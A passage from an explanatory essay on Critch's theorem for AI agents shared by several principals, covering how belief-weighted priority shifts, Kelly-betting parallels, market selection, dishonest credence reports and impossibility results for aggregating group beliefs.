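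How long this takes depends on how often the agent observes something that the principals predict differently. If two governments disagree only about whether a yearly inspection will find a violation, 230 observations would take 230 years. But a camera that takes 30 frames a second could supply 22,000 observations in about 12 minutes. If each frame had some independent feature whose probability Bob set one percentage point too low, he would lose nearly all his weight in that time. The feature could be as unimportant as image noise, since the rule counts every prediction equally.

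### Principals who can learn

So far Bob has kept expecting 50% whatever he sees, but Critch's theorem doesn't require this. A principal's prior covers whole sequences of observations, so a principal can start with several hypotheses and learn which is right.

Suppose Bob gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the signal appears 50% of the time and that it appears 60% of the time. His probability for any sequence of observations is then at least half of Alice's. The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's can therefore never rise above 2, so her weight can never exceed two thirds, however long the agent runs. Even if Bob gives Alice's hypothesis only a 10% chance, her weight can never exceed 91%.

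Doubt protects Bob less if he spreads it too widely. Suppose he starts by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 100 observations with 60 signals, Alice has 89% of the weight, about the same as against the stubborn Bob. After 10,000 observations with 6,000 signals, this Bob has about 1%, whereas the stubborn Bob would have less than one part in 10^87. He has learned the frequency almost perfectly by then, but his share shrank while he was learning it because Alice already knew it, and he keeps falling behind, though ever more slowly. Blume and Easley proved a general version of this in 2006. Other things being equal, markets favor Bayesian learners who have fewer unknown quantities to estimate.

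Learning also has a weakness if the world changes. Suppose the signal appears 60% of the time for 1,000 observations, and 50% of the time after that. The stubborn Bob is now more accurate than Alice, but he typically needs almost another 1,000 observations to return to equal weights. For about the first 760 of them, his weight stays below 1%, so the agent serves Alice almost exclusively even though her predictions are worse. Easley and colleagues show that an ordinary Bayesian investor has the same problem, taking longer to abandon a hypothesis the longer it has been right.

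Their remedy is to add 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis after the update at step t, and then rescale the weights. This keeps the weights of discredited hypotheses large enough to recover quickly. If the world never changes, the investor still loses only a bounded amount, with high probability. A shared agent could do the same with its principals' weights, but this would depart from the belief-weighted rule, and the agent's policy would generally no longer be Pareto optimal by the principals' own priors. Principals who expect the world to change could avoid this problem by including that possibility in their priors.

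### Influence as a Kelly bet

The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for how much to stake on a favourable bet. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which also makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. Suppose a ticket costs m dollars and pays $1 if an event happens. A bettor whose credence p in the event is higher than m should spend a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her money on tickets.

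In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) worked out what happens when everyone in a market follows this rule. The price settles at the average of the bettors' credences, weighted by their wealth. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m, their credence divided by the price, so shares of wealth change in the same way that probabilities do under Bayes' rule.

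If Alice and Bob each have $50 to bet on the colour of the cake, the price of a ticket on red is $0.50. Alice, who is 90% sure of red, stakes 80% of her money, or $40, and Bob stakes $40 on green. After a red cake, Alice has $90 and Bob has $10, matching the priority weights of 0.9 and 0.1. They stake less when they disagree less, so on a single sensor reading Alice would stake about 11% of her money and Bob about 9%.

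Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with fixed, randomly chosen credences. After 15 rounds in which the event had happened 10 times, the distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the credences of a Bayesian who had started with no idea of the frequency. Since the bettors' credences were fixed, the distribution changed only because money moved from the less accurate bettors to the more accurate ones.

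The alignment researcher Abram Demski connected this to Critch's theorem in a blog post, *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* The priority weights also follow Bayes' rule, so the members of a coalition with a Pareto optimal policy behave as if they were betting their influence by the Kelly criterion.

Demski found this puzzling. The usual reason to follow the Kelly criterion is that one's utility is logarithmic in what one stakes, but utility is rarely logarithmic in influence and can even jump at a threshold. In the original cake example, Alice gets half a cake at any weight between 1/3 and 2/3, so a selfish Alice should not care whether her weight is 0.4 or 0.6 but should care very much about passing 2/3. One would expect her to ignore bets that cannot take her past a threshold and to think hard about those that can, but the Kelly formula takes no account of thresholds. Demski concluded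 that the bets make sense only as altruism, with members exchanging influence to keep the whole group's policy Pareto optimal.

A commenter replied that ordinary mutual gain is enough to explain the bets. Alice and Bob prefer an even split to the bet once half a cake is worth more than 27, and the robot, using its shifted weights, switches to an even split at the same value. The weights therefore lead the robot to do what both owners selfishly wanted when they signed.

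The commenter argues that the puzzle comes from treating influence as if it were money. The 0.1 Bob has left after a red cake reflects how bad an outcome he was willing to risk in a case he thought unlikely, and he can't spend it. Another commenter accepted this, and it does seem to resolve the puzzle. Nobody has to want weight for its own sake, and a shift in weight matters to either owner only if it crosses a threshold.

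Cautious gamblers often stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to staking the full amount after moving one's credence part of the way towards the market price. A principal who wanted to lose influence more slowly could similarly ask the agent to use a mixture of both principals' credences. One online forecasting contest supports this kind of deference, since the simple average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

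Caution by everyone has a drawback, though. When all 100 simulated bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth remained more evenly spread after 150 rounds, but the market price kept fluctuating, roughly as if older results counted for less. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that each bettor should instead learn how far to trust the market. A bettor who starts by dividing her money equally between her own forecasts and the market's, and then lets the split change with the results, can lose at most half of it. Bob got the same protection by giving even odds to Alice's hypothesis.

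### When markets reward accuracy and when they don't

Economists have long argued that people who predict badly lose money in markets, and some have used this to explain why prices should be accurate. But Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, notes that accurate traders did not always win in earlier work by Blume and Easley. In that work, if all traders saved at the same rate, those who maximised the expected logarithm of their returns ended up with everything, but if no trader maximised this, the richest were not necessarily the most accurate. Sandroni instead let traders choose how much to save, and showed that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper and the others lose everything in the long run.

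*Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker 2016), a set of lecture slides, lists the conditions. Traders must maximise expected utility, the total amount of goods must stay within fixed limits, some trader must eventually make accurate predictions, and markets must be complete, meaning that traders can bet on every event that matters. Sandroni's standard of accuracy is strict because it covers events that stretch over the whole future. Beker gives the example of a trader who starts with no idea how often a fair coin lands heads. The trader eventually learns that it lands heads half the time, but at every stage gives zero probability to the long-run frequency being exactly one half, and so never meets the standard.

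Blume and Easley's 2006 paper extended the result from complete markets to every Pareto optimal allocation, so it applies to a shared agent. Such an agent can make its policy depend on anything it observes, which in effect lets its principals bet on every observation.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give a simple version for events that are independent of each other. Each trader has a survival index:

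survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs

The discount factor measures patience. A trader with a factor of 0.95 values something next period at 95% of what it would be worth now. The consumption of any trader whose index is below the highest falls towards zero.

Patience can therefore make up for inaccuracy. Suppose that Alice, who correctly expects a signal 60% of the time, has a discount factor of 0.95, and Bob, who expects it 50% of the time, has one of 0.97. Alice's index is −0.0513 and Bob's is slightly higher at −0.0506, so Alice vanishes. The same would happen with a shared agent if the principals' utility functions discounted the future at these rates. Alice would trade away her later influence for more of what she wanted early on, and Bob would end up in control despite his worse predictions.

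The result can also fail if total resources grow without limit, because the shape of the utility functions then matters too. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally patient, but Alice's utility is the logarithm of what she consumes and Bob's is the square root, so extra resources lose their value more slowly for him. By Blume and Easley's formula, if the total grew by more than about 4% per observation, Bob would eventually receive almost everything, even though Alice's predictions were better. In an agreement about a rapidly expanding economy, patience and growth could matter more than accuracy.

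When markets are incomplete, accurate traders can lose to inaccurate ones for a different reason. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, traders can buy only one asset, which is certain to double their money each period. One trader knows this, but another wrongly believes it will triple and therefore saves more. The accurate trader cannot bet against the optimist, because no asset pays only if the optimist is wrong. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to less than 2% in ten periods. In a more complicated version of the example, adding assets that let the two bet on their disagreement reverses the result.

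Even complete markets don't always remove bad predictors. Beker describes a counterexample, from work with Emilio Espino, in which one trader learns the truth and another never does, yet both survive. The earlier theorems don't cover these traders' priors.

Selecting the best predictor also doesn't always give the best prediction. Suppose the signal appears 60% of the time, but Alice expects 70% and Bob expects 50%. Their average is exactly right. Bob's relative entropy is slightly lower than Alice's (0.020 against 0.023), so he slowly gains weight, and after about 1,900 observations he typically has 99%. A market price that began at 60% would have moved close to 50%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes the standard models because their markets select the most accurate trader and so lose the accuracy they could have gained from opposite errors cancelling out.

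The principals of a shared agent could make their own market incomplete by agreeing to forbid the agent to change its priorities in response to certain observations, such as the colour of a cake. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge such restrictions when traders' beliefs differ. The restriction would protect Bob from losing influence because of observations that neither principal cares about, but both would have to give up bets that they expect to win.

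## When one partner knows less

Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake, but neither has inside information. In Critch's podcast example, the host knows that the recording service is careless with privacy and that the guest has no idea. Critch told Filan that going ahead amounts to two bets, because each of them is betting that they will like the plan. The guest loses, and so does the guest's neighbour, who never agreed to anything, when somebody recovers private conversations from faint sounds on the recording.

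### A deal that depends on a mistake

To illustrate the mistake, suppose the guest would otherwise spend the day writing, which is worth 5 to them. The interview is worth 10 if the recording stays private and −20 if it leaks. The guest puts the chance of a leak at 5%, which makes the interview worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so they accept. The host puts the chance at 60%, which would make the interview worth −8 to the guest. The guest would decline if they thought the chance was above about 17%.

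Bargaining for further gains makes things worse for the guest. Suppose the first draft of the agreement has the host pay $100 if the recording leaks. The guest expects this clause to be worth $5, while the host expects it to cost $60. If the host offers the guest $20 to drop the clause, both expect to gain, so an agreement that keeps it is not Pareto optimal. But dropping it removes protection that the guest needs.

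A podcast lasts an hour or two and the guest can turn down the next invitation, but under the belief-weighted rule a badly informed principal keeps losing bets of this kind for as long as the agent observes. Discovering the truth might not stop the losses, because the rule scores each principal by its prior at signing, updated only on what the agent observes. A principal that read about its mistake in a newspaper would keep losing weight in the agent's decisions unless the other side agreed to reopen the deal, which it would have little reason to do.

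### Consent, incentives and the stock market

The simplest defence of the rule is that everybody signed. Most people also seem to put up with unequally informed trades, but that is weaker evidence of consent. Critch said that if you tell thirty people everyone is clearly happy to meet at 6 a.m., they may all keep quiet because each thinks nobody else minds. Critch knows people who consider it wrong to bargain without transparency, and could imagine a future in which informed trade is a right, as education is now.

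Filan replied that full disclosure can take a great deal of effort or even be impossible. A guest knows from a lifetime of conversations what they will be like on a podcast, and could hardly pass all of that on to the host. Critch agreed that it would take a lot of work, and was content to have done that day's interview with unequal information. But the objection applies much more to skill and experience than to plain facts. For example, the host could have told the guest about the recording service in one sentence.

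The rule also leads to more agreements, since each bet adds to what both sides expect to gain from cooperating. These extra agreements are not all good, because they include the podcast deal, which the guest should have refused. Critch accepted that calling off the podcast might be the right outcome. With AI, Critch was more worried about failed deals, which could lead to war or to companies wasting effort in battles over technical standards. Most of the people who would suffer from a war are not part of the negotiations, and a deal based on a mistake may still be better for them than no deal.

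A third argument is that people who gain from accuracy will work to become more accurate. Critch granted that the stock market has this effect. The incentive would be weaker with a shared agent, because the priors are fixed at signing. Principals would have a strong reason to study before the negotiation, but the rule would not reward new research afterwards. Some of the studying would also be useless to anyone else, such as learning to predict the colour of a cake.

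The rule also gives principals a worse incentive, because only the gap between the two parties' prediction errors matters. Alice gains as much by adding to Bob's error as by reducing her own by the same amount. Once her own predictions are nearly perfect, she can speed up the shift only by keeping Bob uninformed. Filan suggested to Critch that an AI which rewarded people for knowing things would encourage insider trading or fooling others, and would not be stable. Critch agreed, and said that the paper doesn't really address this.

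Filan's best evidence on the other side was that markets last even when some participants know more than others. Filan argued that the stock market and the search for a partner both leave most people better off than staying out, and that neither faces a serious revolt. Critch, who once worked in finance, thought the stock market does some good and would not abolish it, but objected that only a small minority can afford the best predictions, and people without a large institution behind them get left out. Index funds don't close that gap because, as Critch pointed out, nobody becomes a billionaire by buying them.

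The comparison with the stock market supports the rule only where the stakes are limited. An investor who does badly keeps their vote, their legal rights and the chance to earn more money, but a principal who does badly under the belief-weighted rule loses its say in what the agent does, possibly for good. Critch hoped people would not lock the whole future into an arrangement that left huge numbers of people, or entire value systems, without a say.

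### Would well-informed people still disagree?

The host's offer of $20 should have made the guest suspicious. A guest who wondered why anyone would pay so much to remove a clause that will probably never apply might raise the 5%, ask for more money, or pull out. The theorem assumes that the principals have already been through this process and still disagree, which Critch calls a "critical" assumption. The podcast example doesn't meet this assumption, because the guest doesn't know what the host believes, but it shows what could go wrong if people used the rule anyway.

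In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people's present credences must be equal, even if they rest on different information, when two conditions hold. First, the two people started with the same prior, meaning the credences they had before either of them learned anything, which is much earlier than the signing of an agreement. Second, their present credences are *common knowledge*: both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

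Suppose a host and a guest both initially believe that half of all recording services are careless. Each then reads a different independent review of the same service, and such reviews are right two times out of three. The host's review rates the service careless, so the host's credence that it is careless rises to 2/3. The guest's review rates it careful, so the guest's credence falls to 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out which verdict the other read, and both return to 1/2 because the two reviews cancel out.

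If Aumann's conditions held, the principals of a shared agent would have the same credences when they signed, and their priority weights would never change. Critch gave Filan two reasons why the conditions rarely hold for people. One is that people start from different priors, which come from their genes and early culture, before they have met many other people. Even educated adults may have dealt mainly with their own culture.

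The other reason is that people seldom know exactly what they disagree about. Critch imagined two people arguing over whether people should have privacy from AI systems. They discuss what "privacy" means, then what "should" means, and reduce the argument to a prediction about whether people without privacy will become distressed. They stop there, without checking whether "distressed" includes feeling slightly sweaty. In Critch's experience, talking for longer always uncovers such a confusion or a difference in information.

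Critch's own theorem requires principals with different beliefs, and different starting points help meet that condition. But the theorem also requires the principals to know each other's beliefs, and they don't if people are usually mistaken about the nature of their disagreements. Critch and Russell relax this second condition in a footnote, accepting any persistent disagreement that the agent cannot mediate. But someone must still decide when the parties have talked for long enough.

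Some economists doubt that different priors justify disagreement. Tyler Cowen and Hanson suggest in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that much ordinary disagreement comes from random influences on belief and from people's assumption that they reason better than others. Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that people should also have beliefs about where their priors came from, and that two Bayesians can have different priors only if they also disagree about how they got them. Suppose the guest trusts companies because of a happy childhood in a small town. If the guest accepts that this childhood had nothing to do with how this company behaves, it is hard to see why the guest should rely on that trust rather than the host's suspicion. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's argument, describes it as interesting but "not clearly right".

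Filan thought that people could partly overcome the problem by reasoning. Someone who learns a new rule of logic changes how they form beliefs, and people from different cultures might argue their way towards a common prior. Critch agreed that people change their minds by thinking, without any new observation, and said that the framework has a major shortcoming because its principals don't do this. An agent built on the theorem would hold people to priors that they might have abandoned after more thought.

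For a negotiator, whether a disagreement is rational matters less than how much of it would disappear if the parties talked. Critch told Filan that a mediator should try not to disturb people's preferences, but that people can improve each other's beliefs by sharing information. Critch wanted designers to give the institutions that govern powerful AI systems ways to share information, so that they all start out knowing the same things. Sharing would leave fewer bets to make and might prevent some deals, as it would have prevented the podcast.

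### Paying for information with influence

A party that knows more may want something in return for sharing what it knows. Critch's 2017 paper lists this "information trade" among its unsolved problems. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she might accept a lower starting weight in exchange for learning what he saw.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a farm robot that works 100 hours a season for each of them. Alice has to choose between two crops. Only one will grow in her soil, and she has no idea which. The right crop will produce one sack for each hour of the robot's work. Bob knows which crop it is because he has seen a soil test. Without his help, Alice expects 50 sacks. If she knew the right crop, she could get 50 sacks from 50 hours, so she should be willing to give Bob up to half of her robot time for telling her.

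Alice has to give Bob the hours before she can tell whether his information is any good, and once he has them, he loses nothing by naming a crop at random. She could instead promise him hours from next season if the crop grows, which gives him a reason to tell the truth. Bob's influence then depends on the accuracy of his prediction, much as it does under the belief-weighted rule. Unlike that rule, this arrangement gives Alice the benefit of his knowledge before she has to act.

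Critch suggested another approach, in which each principal states its credence as a function of the other's. Alice might say that her credence would be 40% if Bob's were 60%, and 70% if his were 90%. The agent would then look for a pair of credences that fits both principals' statements. But several pairs may fit, and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a later design that solves a similar problem with money. A client posts its own forecast and offers to pay for a better one. Sellers submit forecasts and stake money on them, and the market combines the forecasts. Once the outcome is known, the client pays according to how much the combined forecast improved on the one it posted. The client expects to pay least if it posts what it really believes, so it has no reason to pretend to know less than it does. Under certain conditions,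 the sellers also do best by being honest. Adapting this to a shared agent would mean replacing the money with priority weight, so a client who needed a lot of help could end up with very little control.

### A lie that pays

Critch's paper also leaves open how to get honest reports. Partners may be tempted, for example, to exaggerate their disagreement points, which are what they would get without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, each values every dollar equally, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. If Alice falsely claims that she could get $40 elsewhere, the solution gives her $70. If both claim they could get more than $50 elsewhere, no division satisfies both claims and they lose the $100.

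Principals can also lie about their credences. In the cake example, with equal starting weights and half a cake worth 20, suppose Alice tells the robot she has no idea what colour the cake will be. If it is red, her weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 against Bob's 0.05, or 83% of the total, so she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her weight is 0.25 against Bob's 0.45, or 36%, which is just enough for an even split. An honest Alice would have got nothing if the cake was green, so lying helps her in that case and leaves her no worse off in the other.

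The lie works because Alice gains nothing from having a weight above two thirds. She gives up some weight after a red cake, where she has more than she needs, and gains some after a green one. But Bob can lie too. The table shows what Alice and Bob expect, in that order, based on their real credences.

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims to have no idea |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
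| **Alice claims to have no idea** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice and Bob each do better by claiming ignorance, whatever the other does. If both claim ignorance, the robot has no disagreement to bet on and cuts the cake in half, so they lose all the gains that were supposed to make the rule attractive. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the owners know each other's credences.

### What honest reporting costs

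The same trick works in ordinary bets. In *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, Artem thinks rain is 80% likely and Baani thinks it is 60% likely. They agree to bet at the average, 70%, with Artem staking $10 and Baani $4.29. Each expects to gain about $1.43. But if Artem waits for Baani's number and then claims to think rain is 65% likely, the average falls to 62.5% and Baani has to stake $6. Artem now expects to gain $2.80 and Baani only $0.40.

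*Even Odds*, an earlier essay, derives a rule that removes this temptation. It shrinks the bet as the two stated credences get closer. Each person stakes an agreed maximum multiplied by

(own credence in their side)² − (opponent's credence in that side)²

With a maximum of $10, Artem stakes 10 × (0.8² − 0.6²) = $2.80 if he is honest, and Baani stakes $1.20. Each expects to gain $0.40. If Artem claims 65%, he gets better odds, but the bet is much smaller and he expects to gain only about $0.18.

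Both people now do better by being honest, but each one's expected gain has fallen from $1.43 to $0.40. Both would like a bigger bet, and if they can arrange one afterwards, the protection against lying disappears. Artem could falsely claim 65% and then suggest multiplying the stakes by ten, for an expected gain of about $1.75. Two governments with a shared agent would face the same temptation every time they renegotiated.

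This inefficiency is hard to avoid. In *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017) found that existing honest betting rules leave people with a lot of money they would still like to bet, and designed a rule that comes close to Pareto optimality. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) reports a proof that no deterministic rule can be Pareto optimal while also keeping people honest, never making a loss and leaving everyone willing to take part. The paper then considers randomized rules.

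Those rules rely on payments of money. In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) studied a problem closer to a shared agent's, in which a group chooses a plan for every possible situation and nobody can make side payments. They looked for rules under which nobody ever gains by lying about their beliefs or values. Any such rule that is also Pareto optimal ex ante must be a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite plan is always chosen.

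Less efficient rules can share control. One such rule would let Bob decide what happens to a red cake and Alice what happens to a green one, unless both ask to swap. Both do ask, because Alice expects red and Bob expects green, so they end up with the original bet. Neither can gain by lying. But a robot following this rule always does what one owner likes best, so it never cuts a cake in half. If half a cake were worth 28, both owners would prefer an even split but could not have it.

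Even this much reward for accuracy disappears if no two situations offer the same set of options. Bahel and Sprumont show that reported beliefs can then have no effect on who decides in which situation. An agent that runs for years would often be in that position. But their results cover rules that have to work for every possible combination of preferences, so parties who already know something about each other's aims might do better.

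Principals can also cheat after signing, by making their predictions come true. *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2007) gives the example of a fashion retailer that promises to pay a penalty if its order falls below a certain size. The retailer and its supplier are in effect betting on demand, but the retailer can avoid the penalty by ordering clothes it doesn't need. The stakes therefore can't exceed what it would cost the retailer to fake the outcome.

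In this model, one party will choose between two actions, and the right choice depends on which of two situations arises, which only that party will see. The parties bet on the action, and neither knows the other's prior. If the loss from faking is the same in both situations, an auction can make the parties bet as much as this limit allows, whatever the spread of possible priors. If faking brings no loss in one of the situations, no mechanism can do this. That would be a serious problem for a shared agent that watched for treaty violations if one of the governments could stage a violation without losing anything.

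## Agreements that rest on contradictory beliefs: the pillow bet

Two people can be honest with each other and still agree to a bet that is certain to leave them worse off as a pair. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) tells the story of two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure it was natural down. Wilson gave down a 10% chance and thought polyester more likely. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, which would ruin it, so the winner would have to spend $50 on a new one.

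Each of them expected to make $35:

0.9 × ($100 − $50) − 0.1 × $100 = $35

But the $100 only moves from one man to the other, and somebody has to replace the pillow whoever wins, so together they are sure to lose $50, whatever is in it. By Stiglitz's credences, the bet costs Wilson $85 on average, much more than Stiglitz expects to gain. The same is true by Wilson's credences, with the roles reversed.

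Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example with higher stakes. Two men agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so each will fight only if he is more than 5/6 sure of winning. If both are 85% sure, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer the duel, and by the ordinary Pareto standard society should prefer it too. The paper argues only that the two men's agreement is no reason to approve of this duel, not that society should ban duels.

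The cake bet resembles both examples. Nobody destroys any cake, but if the owners' utilities are in comparable units, they add up to 30 whatever the cake's colour, instead of the 40 they would get from an even split.

### Spurious unanimity

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) introduced the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement on a choice by parties whose reasons for it contradict each other. In Mongin's example, an international organization offers to pay for a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and its fast-growing neighbour, as soon as everyone agrees. Everyone agrees, but some want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to sweep away a way of life they consider backward, while the rest want it because they expect a little extra convenience and no threat to a way of life they love.

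Mongin argues that the organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to build. People's preference for something doesn't by itself give an outsider a reason to favour it. Their reasons for preferring it might, but here those reasons contradict each other. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the organization needs some other argument for it.

Such cases are not rare, since they need only one conflict of values and a difference in credences, however small. Suppose one government thinks an inspection has a 30% chance of finding a treaty violation and another thinks 20%. Each wants its own candidate to run the inspection agency. Both consider a violation unlikely, so neither would want its candidate's appointment to depend on one. But they could agree to spin a wheel if the inspectors find nothing, with a 30% chance of landing on "yes". The first government then thinks the chance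 of a violation or a "yes" is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%, and the second thinks it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. Both therefore prefer appointing the first government's candidate if either happens and the second's if neither does, rather than the reverse. Mongin shows that people can always construct a bet like this if they can divide events finely enough.

The belief-weighted rule commits a long-lived agent to a long series of bets, so its principals' support for the policy probably contains a lot of spurious unanimity. Agreement on a procedure can be spurious too. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), the supporters and the opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone backs a rule that requires a two-thirds majority.

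### Why a group cannot simply adopt everyone's beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem gives a group a utility function built from its members' utility functions. If the members disagree about facts, the obvious extension is to build the group's credences from theirs as well. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that this cannot work under four conditions:

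- The group's credences depend only on the members' credences.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- The procedure for combining credences respects unanimity.
- The group's choices are always Pareto optimal.

The only procedures that satisfy all four are dictatorial, meaning that the group takes its credences from one member.

Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. It assumes that the group, like each of its members, maximises expected utility using a single set of credences, and that it adopts any preference its members share. If the group only has to adopt strict preferences that everyone holds, one member must dictate either its credences or its values. If it must also adopt a strict preference that some members hold while the rest are indifferent, no group preference meets the conditions.

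In the cake example, some choices affect only Alice, such as whether to swap a small slice of hers for a larger one that she gets only if the cake is red. Bob doesn't care about these choices, so the group must do what Alice prefers, which means using her 90% credence that the cake is red. For choices that affect only Bob, it must use his credence of 10%. A group with a single credence cannot do both, unless it gives no weight to Alice's interests or to Bob's.

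The problem can remain even when people are less sure of their credences. Earlier work had found that a group could give weight to everyone if each member had a range of plausible credences and the ranges overlapped. The condition is stricter when people find some credences more plausible than others, as Nakamura (2025) shows in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* The group must then ignore somebody unless there is a credence that everyone finds most plausible, so even a slight difference over which credence is most plausible causes the problem.

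Sharing the same doubts does not prevent spurious agreement either. Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians considering a reform that will benefit one of them and harm the other, depending on international affairs. Both think the chance that it will benefit the first politician is between 20% and 80%. The reform is worth 30 to the one who benefits and −70 to the other, while the status quo is worth 0 to both. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform has an expected value of 10 to the first politician if the chance is 80%, and to the second if it is 20%. But the reform's total value is −40 whichever of them benefits.

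Critch's rule avoids the impossibility theorems because it evaluates each owner's share using that owner's credences, instead of combining beliefs and values separately as Hylland and Zeckhauser's conditions require. But the agent must then respect every unanimous preference, including the spurious ones. According to Mongin, most writers on the theorems prefer instead to keep a single set of credences for the group and drop the requirement that it always follow unanimous preferences.

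### Unanimity only where beliefs agree

Mongin considered counting unanimity only when people agree on both the relevant probabilities and values. Gilboa and colleagues require agreement only on the probabilities. Their condition covers options for which everyone gives each outcome the same probability, such as a toss of a fair coin. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too.

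This modest condition implies that the group's credences must be a weighted sum of the members' credences, with weights that add up to 1, and that its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The proof starts with an event that every member considers 50% likely. Every member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must therefore be indifferent too, so it also considers the event 50% likely. The rest of the proof extends this to events whose likelihood the members disagree about. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and further conditions are needed to ensure that everyone's weight is positive.

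With equal weights, Alice and Bob's group would give red a credence of 50%. At that credence, the cake bet would be worth 15 to each of them and the even split would be worth 20, so the robot would cut the cake in half. Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that a set of experts could all prefer one option even though the averages of their credences and values favoured another. He thought the averages were the better guide.

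Averaging also changes what a principal gains from being accurate. The better predictor gains influence over the robot's beliefs but not over its goals. If the robot starts with an equal mixture of both owners' credences and sees a red cake, Bayes' rule gives Alice's outlook 90% of the weight in its later forecasts, while the weights on the owners' utilities stay at 50% each.

Recent work has extended the averaging result. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) derives the same form for a group's credences from another restricted unanimity condition. Kurata and Nakamura allow the members' credences to be imprecise and apply a version of unanimity only where tastes do not conflict. Then, for every way of picking one plausible credence from each member, the group must treat some average of those credences as plausible.

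Averaging people's credences can mislead when they have private information. Mongin's example is an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Anyone who drew white will think an even number only 10% likely, because the other person would have to have drawn white too. If both answer odd, the observer can work out that both drew white and that the number is certainly even, although the average of their credences in an even number is 10%.

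*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the condition in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* can force society to follow preferences that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they knew. The principals of a shared agent should therefore exchange information before they average anything. In the urn example, hearing each other's answers would be enough.

### No-betting Pareto dominance

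Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, kept the ordinary Pareto test and added a second condition. Suppose some parties are considering a change from agreement g to agreement f. A party is involved if there is at least one possible state of the world in which it would not be indifferent between the two. Then f *no-betting Pareto dominates* g if both of these are true:

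1. Every party involved strictly prefers f to g, given its own credences.
2. There is a single set of credences under which every party involved would strictly prefer f to g.

Nobody has to hold the credences in the second condition, so people who disagree can still make deals. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but can't afford the risk. Barry thinks it has only a 30% chance, but he is indifferent to risk and will put up the money for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. The deal passes because both would also want it if they shared Agnes's credence, or any other above 1/6.

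Stiglitz and Wilson cannot both gain on average from the pillow bet under the same probability of down. Stiglitz gains only if that probability is above 2/3, and Wilson gains only if it is below 1/3. The cake bet has the same thresholds. If q is the shared probability of red, Alice prefers the bet to an even split when 30q is more than 20, so q must be above 2/3. Bob prefers it when 30(1 − q) is more than 20, so q must be below 1/3, and no value of q meets both conditions.

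The paper proves that people who start with fixed amounts of money and are not risk-seeking can never pass the test by betting with each other. If they all held the same credences, each would need an average payout higher than the amount they started with, so the payouts would have to add up to more money than there is.

The paper also gives a way to check the second condition without choosing a set of credences. An agreement passes if, for every weighting of the parties' utilities, there is some state in which the weighted average is higher than before. With equal weights, the cake bet gives an average of 15 whether the cake is red or green, while the even split gives 20, so the bet fails. A mediator could do this calculation without asking for anyone's credences, so Alice could not influence it by pretending to have no idea about the colour, though she could still lie about her utilities.

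The cake bet kept the owners together when each could get 23 by leaving, but it also fails the no-betting test against leaving, since q would have to be above 77% for Alice and below 23% for Bob. Forbidding the bet would end the partnership. But under any shared belief, at least one owner would do better by leaving, because their utilities from the cake add up to at most 40 and they would need more than 46 in total for both to prefer staying.

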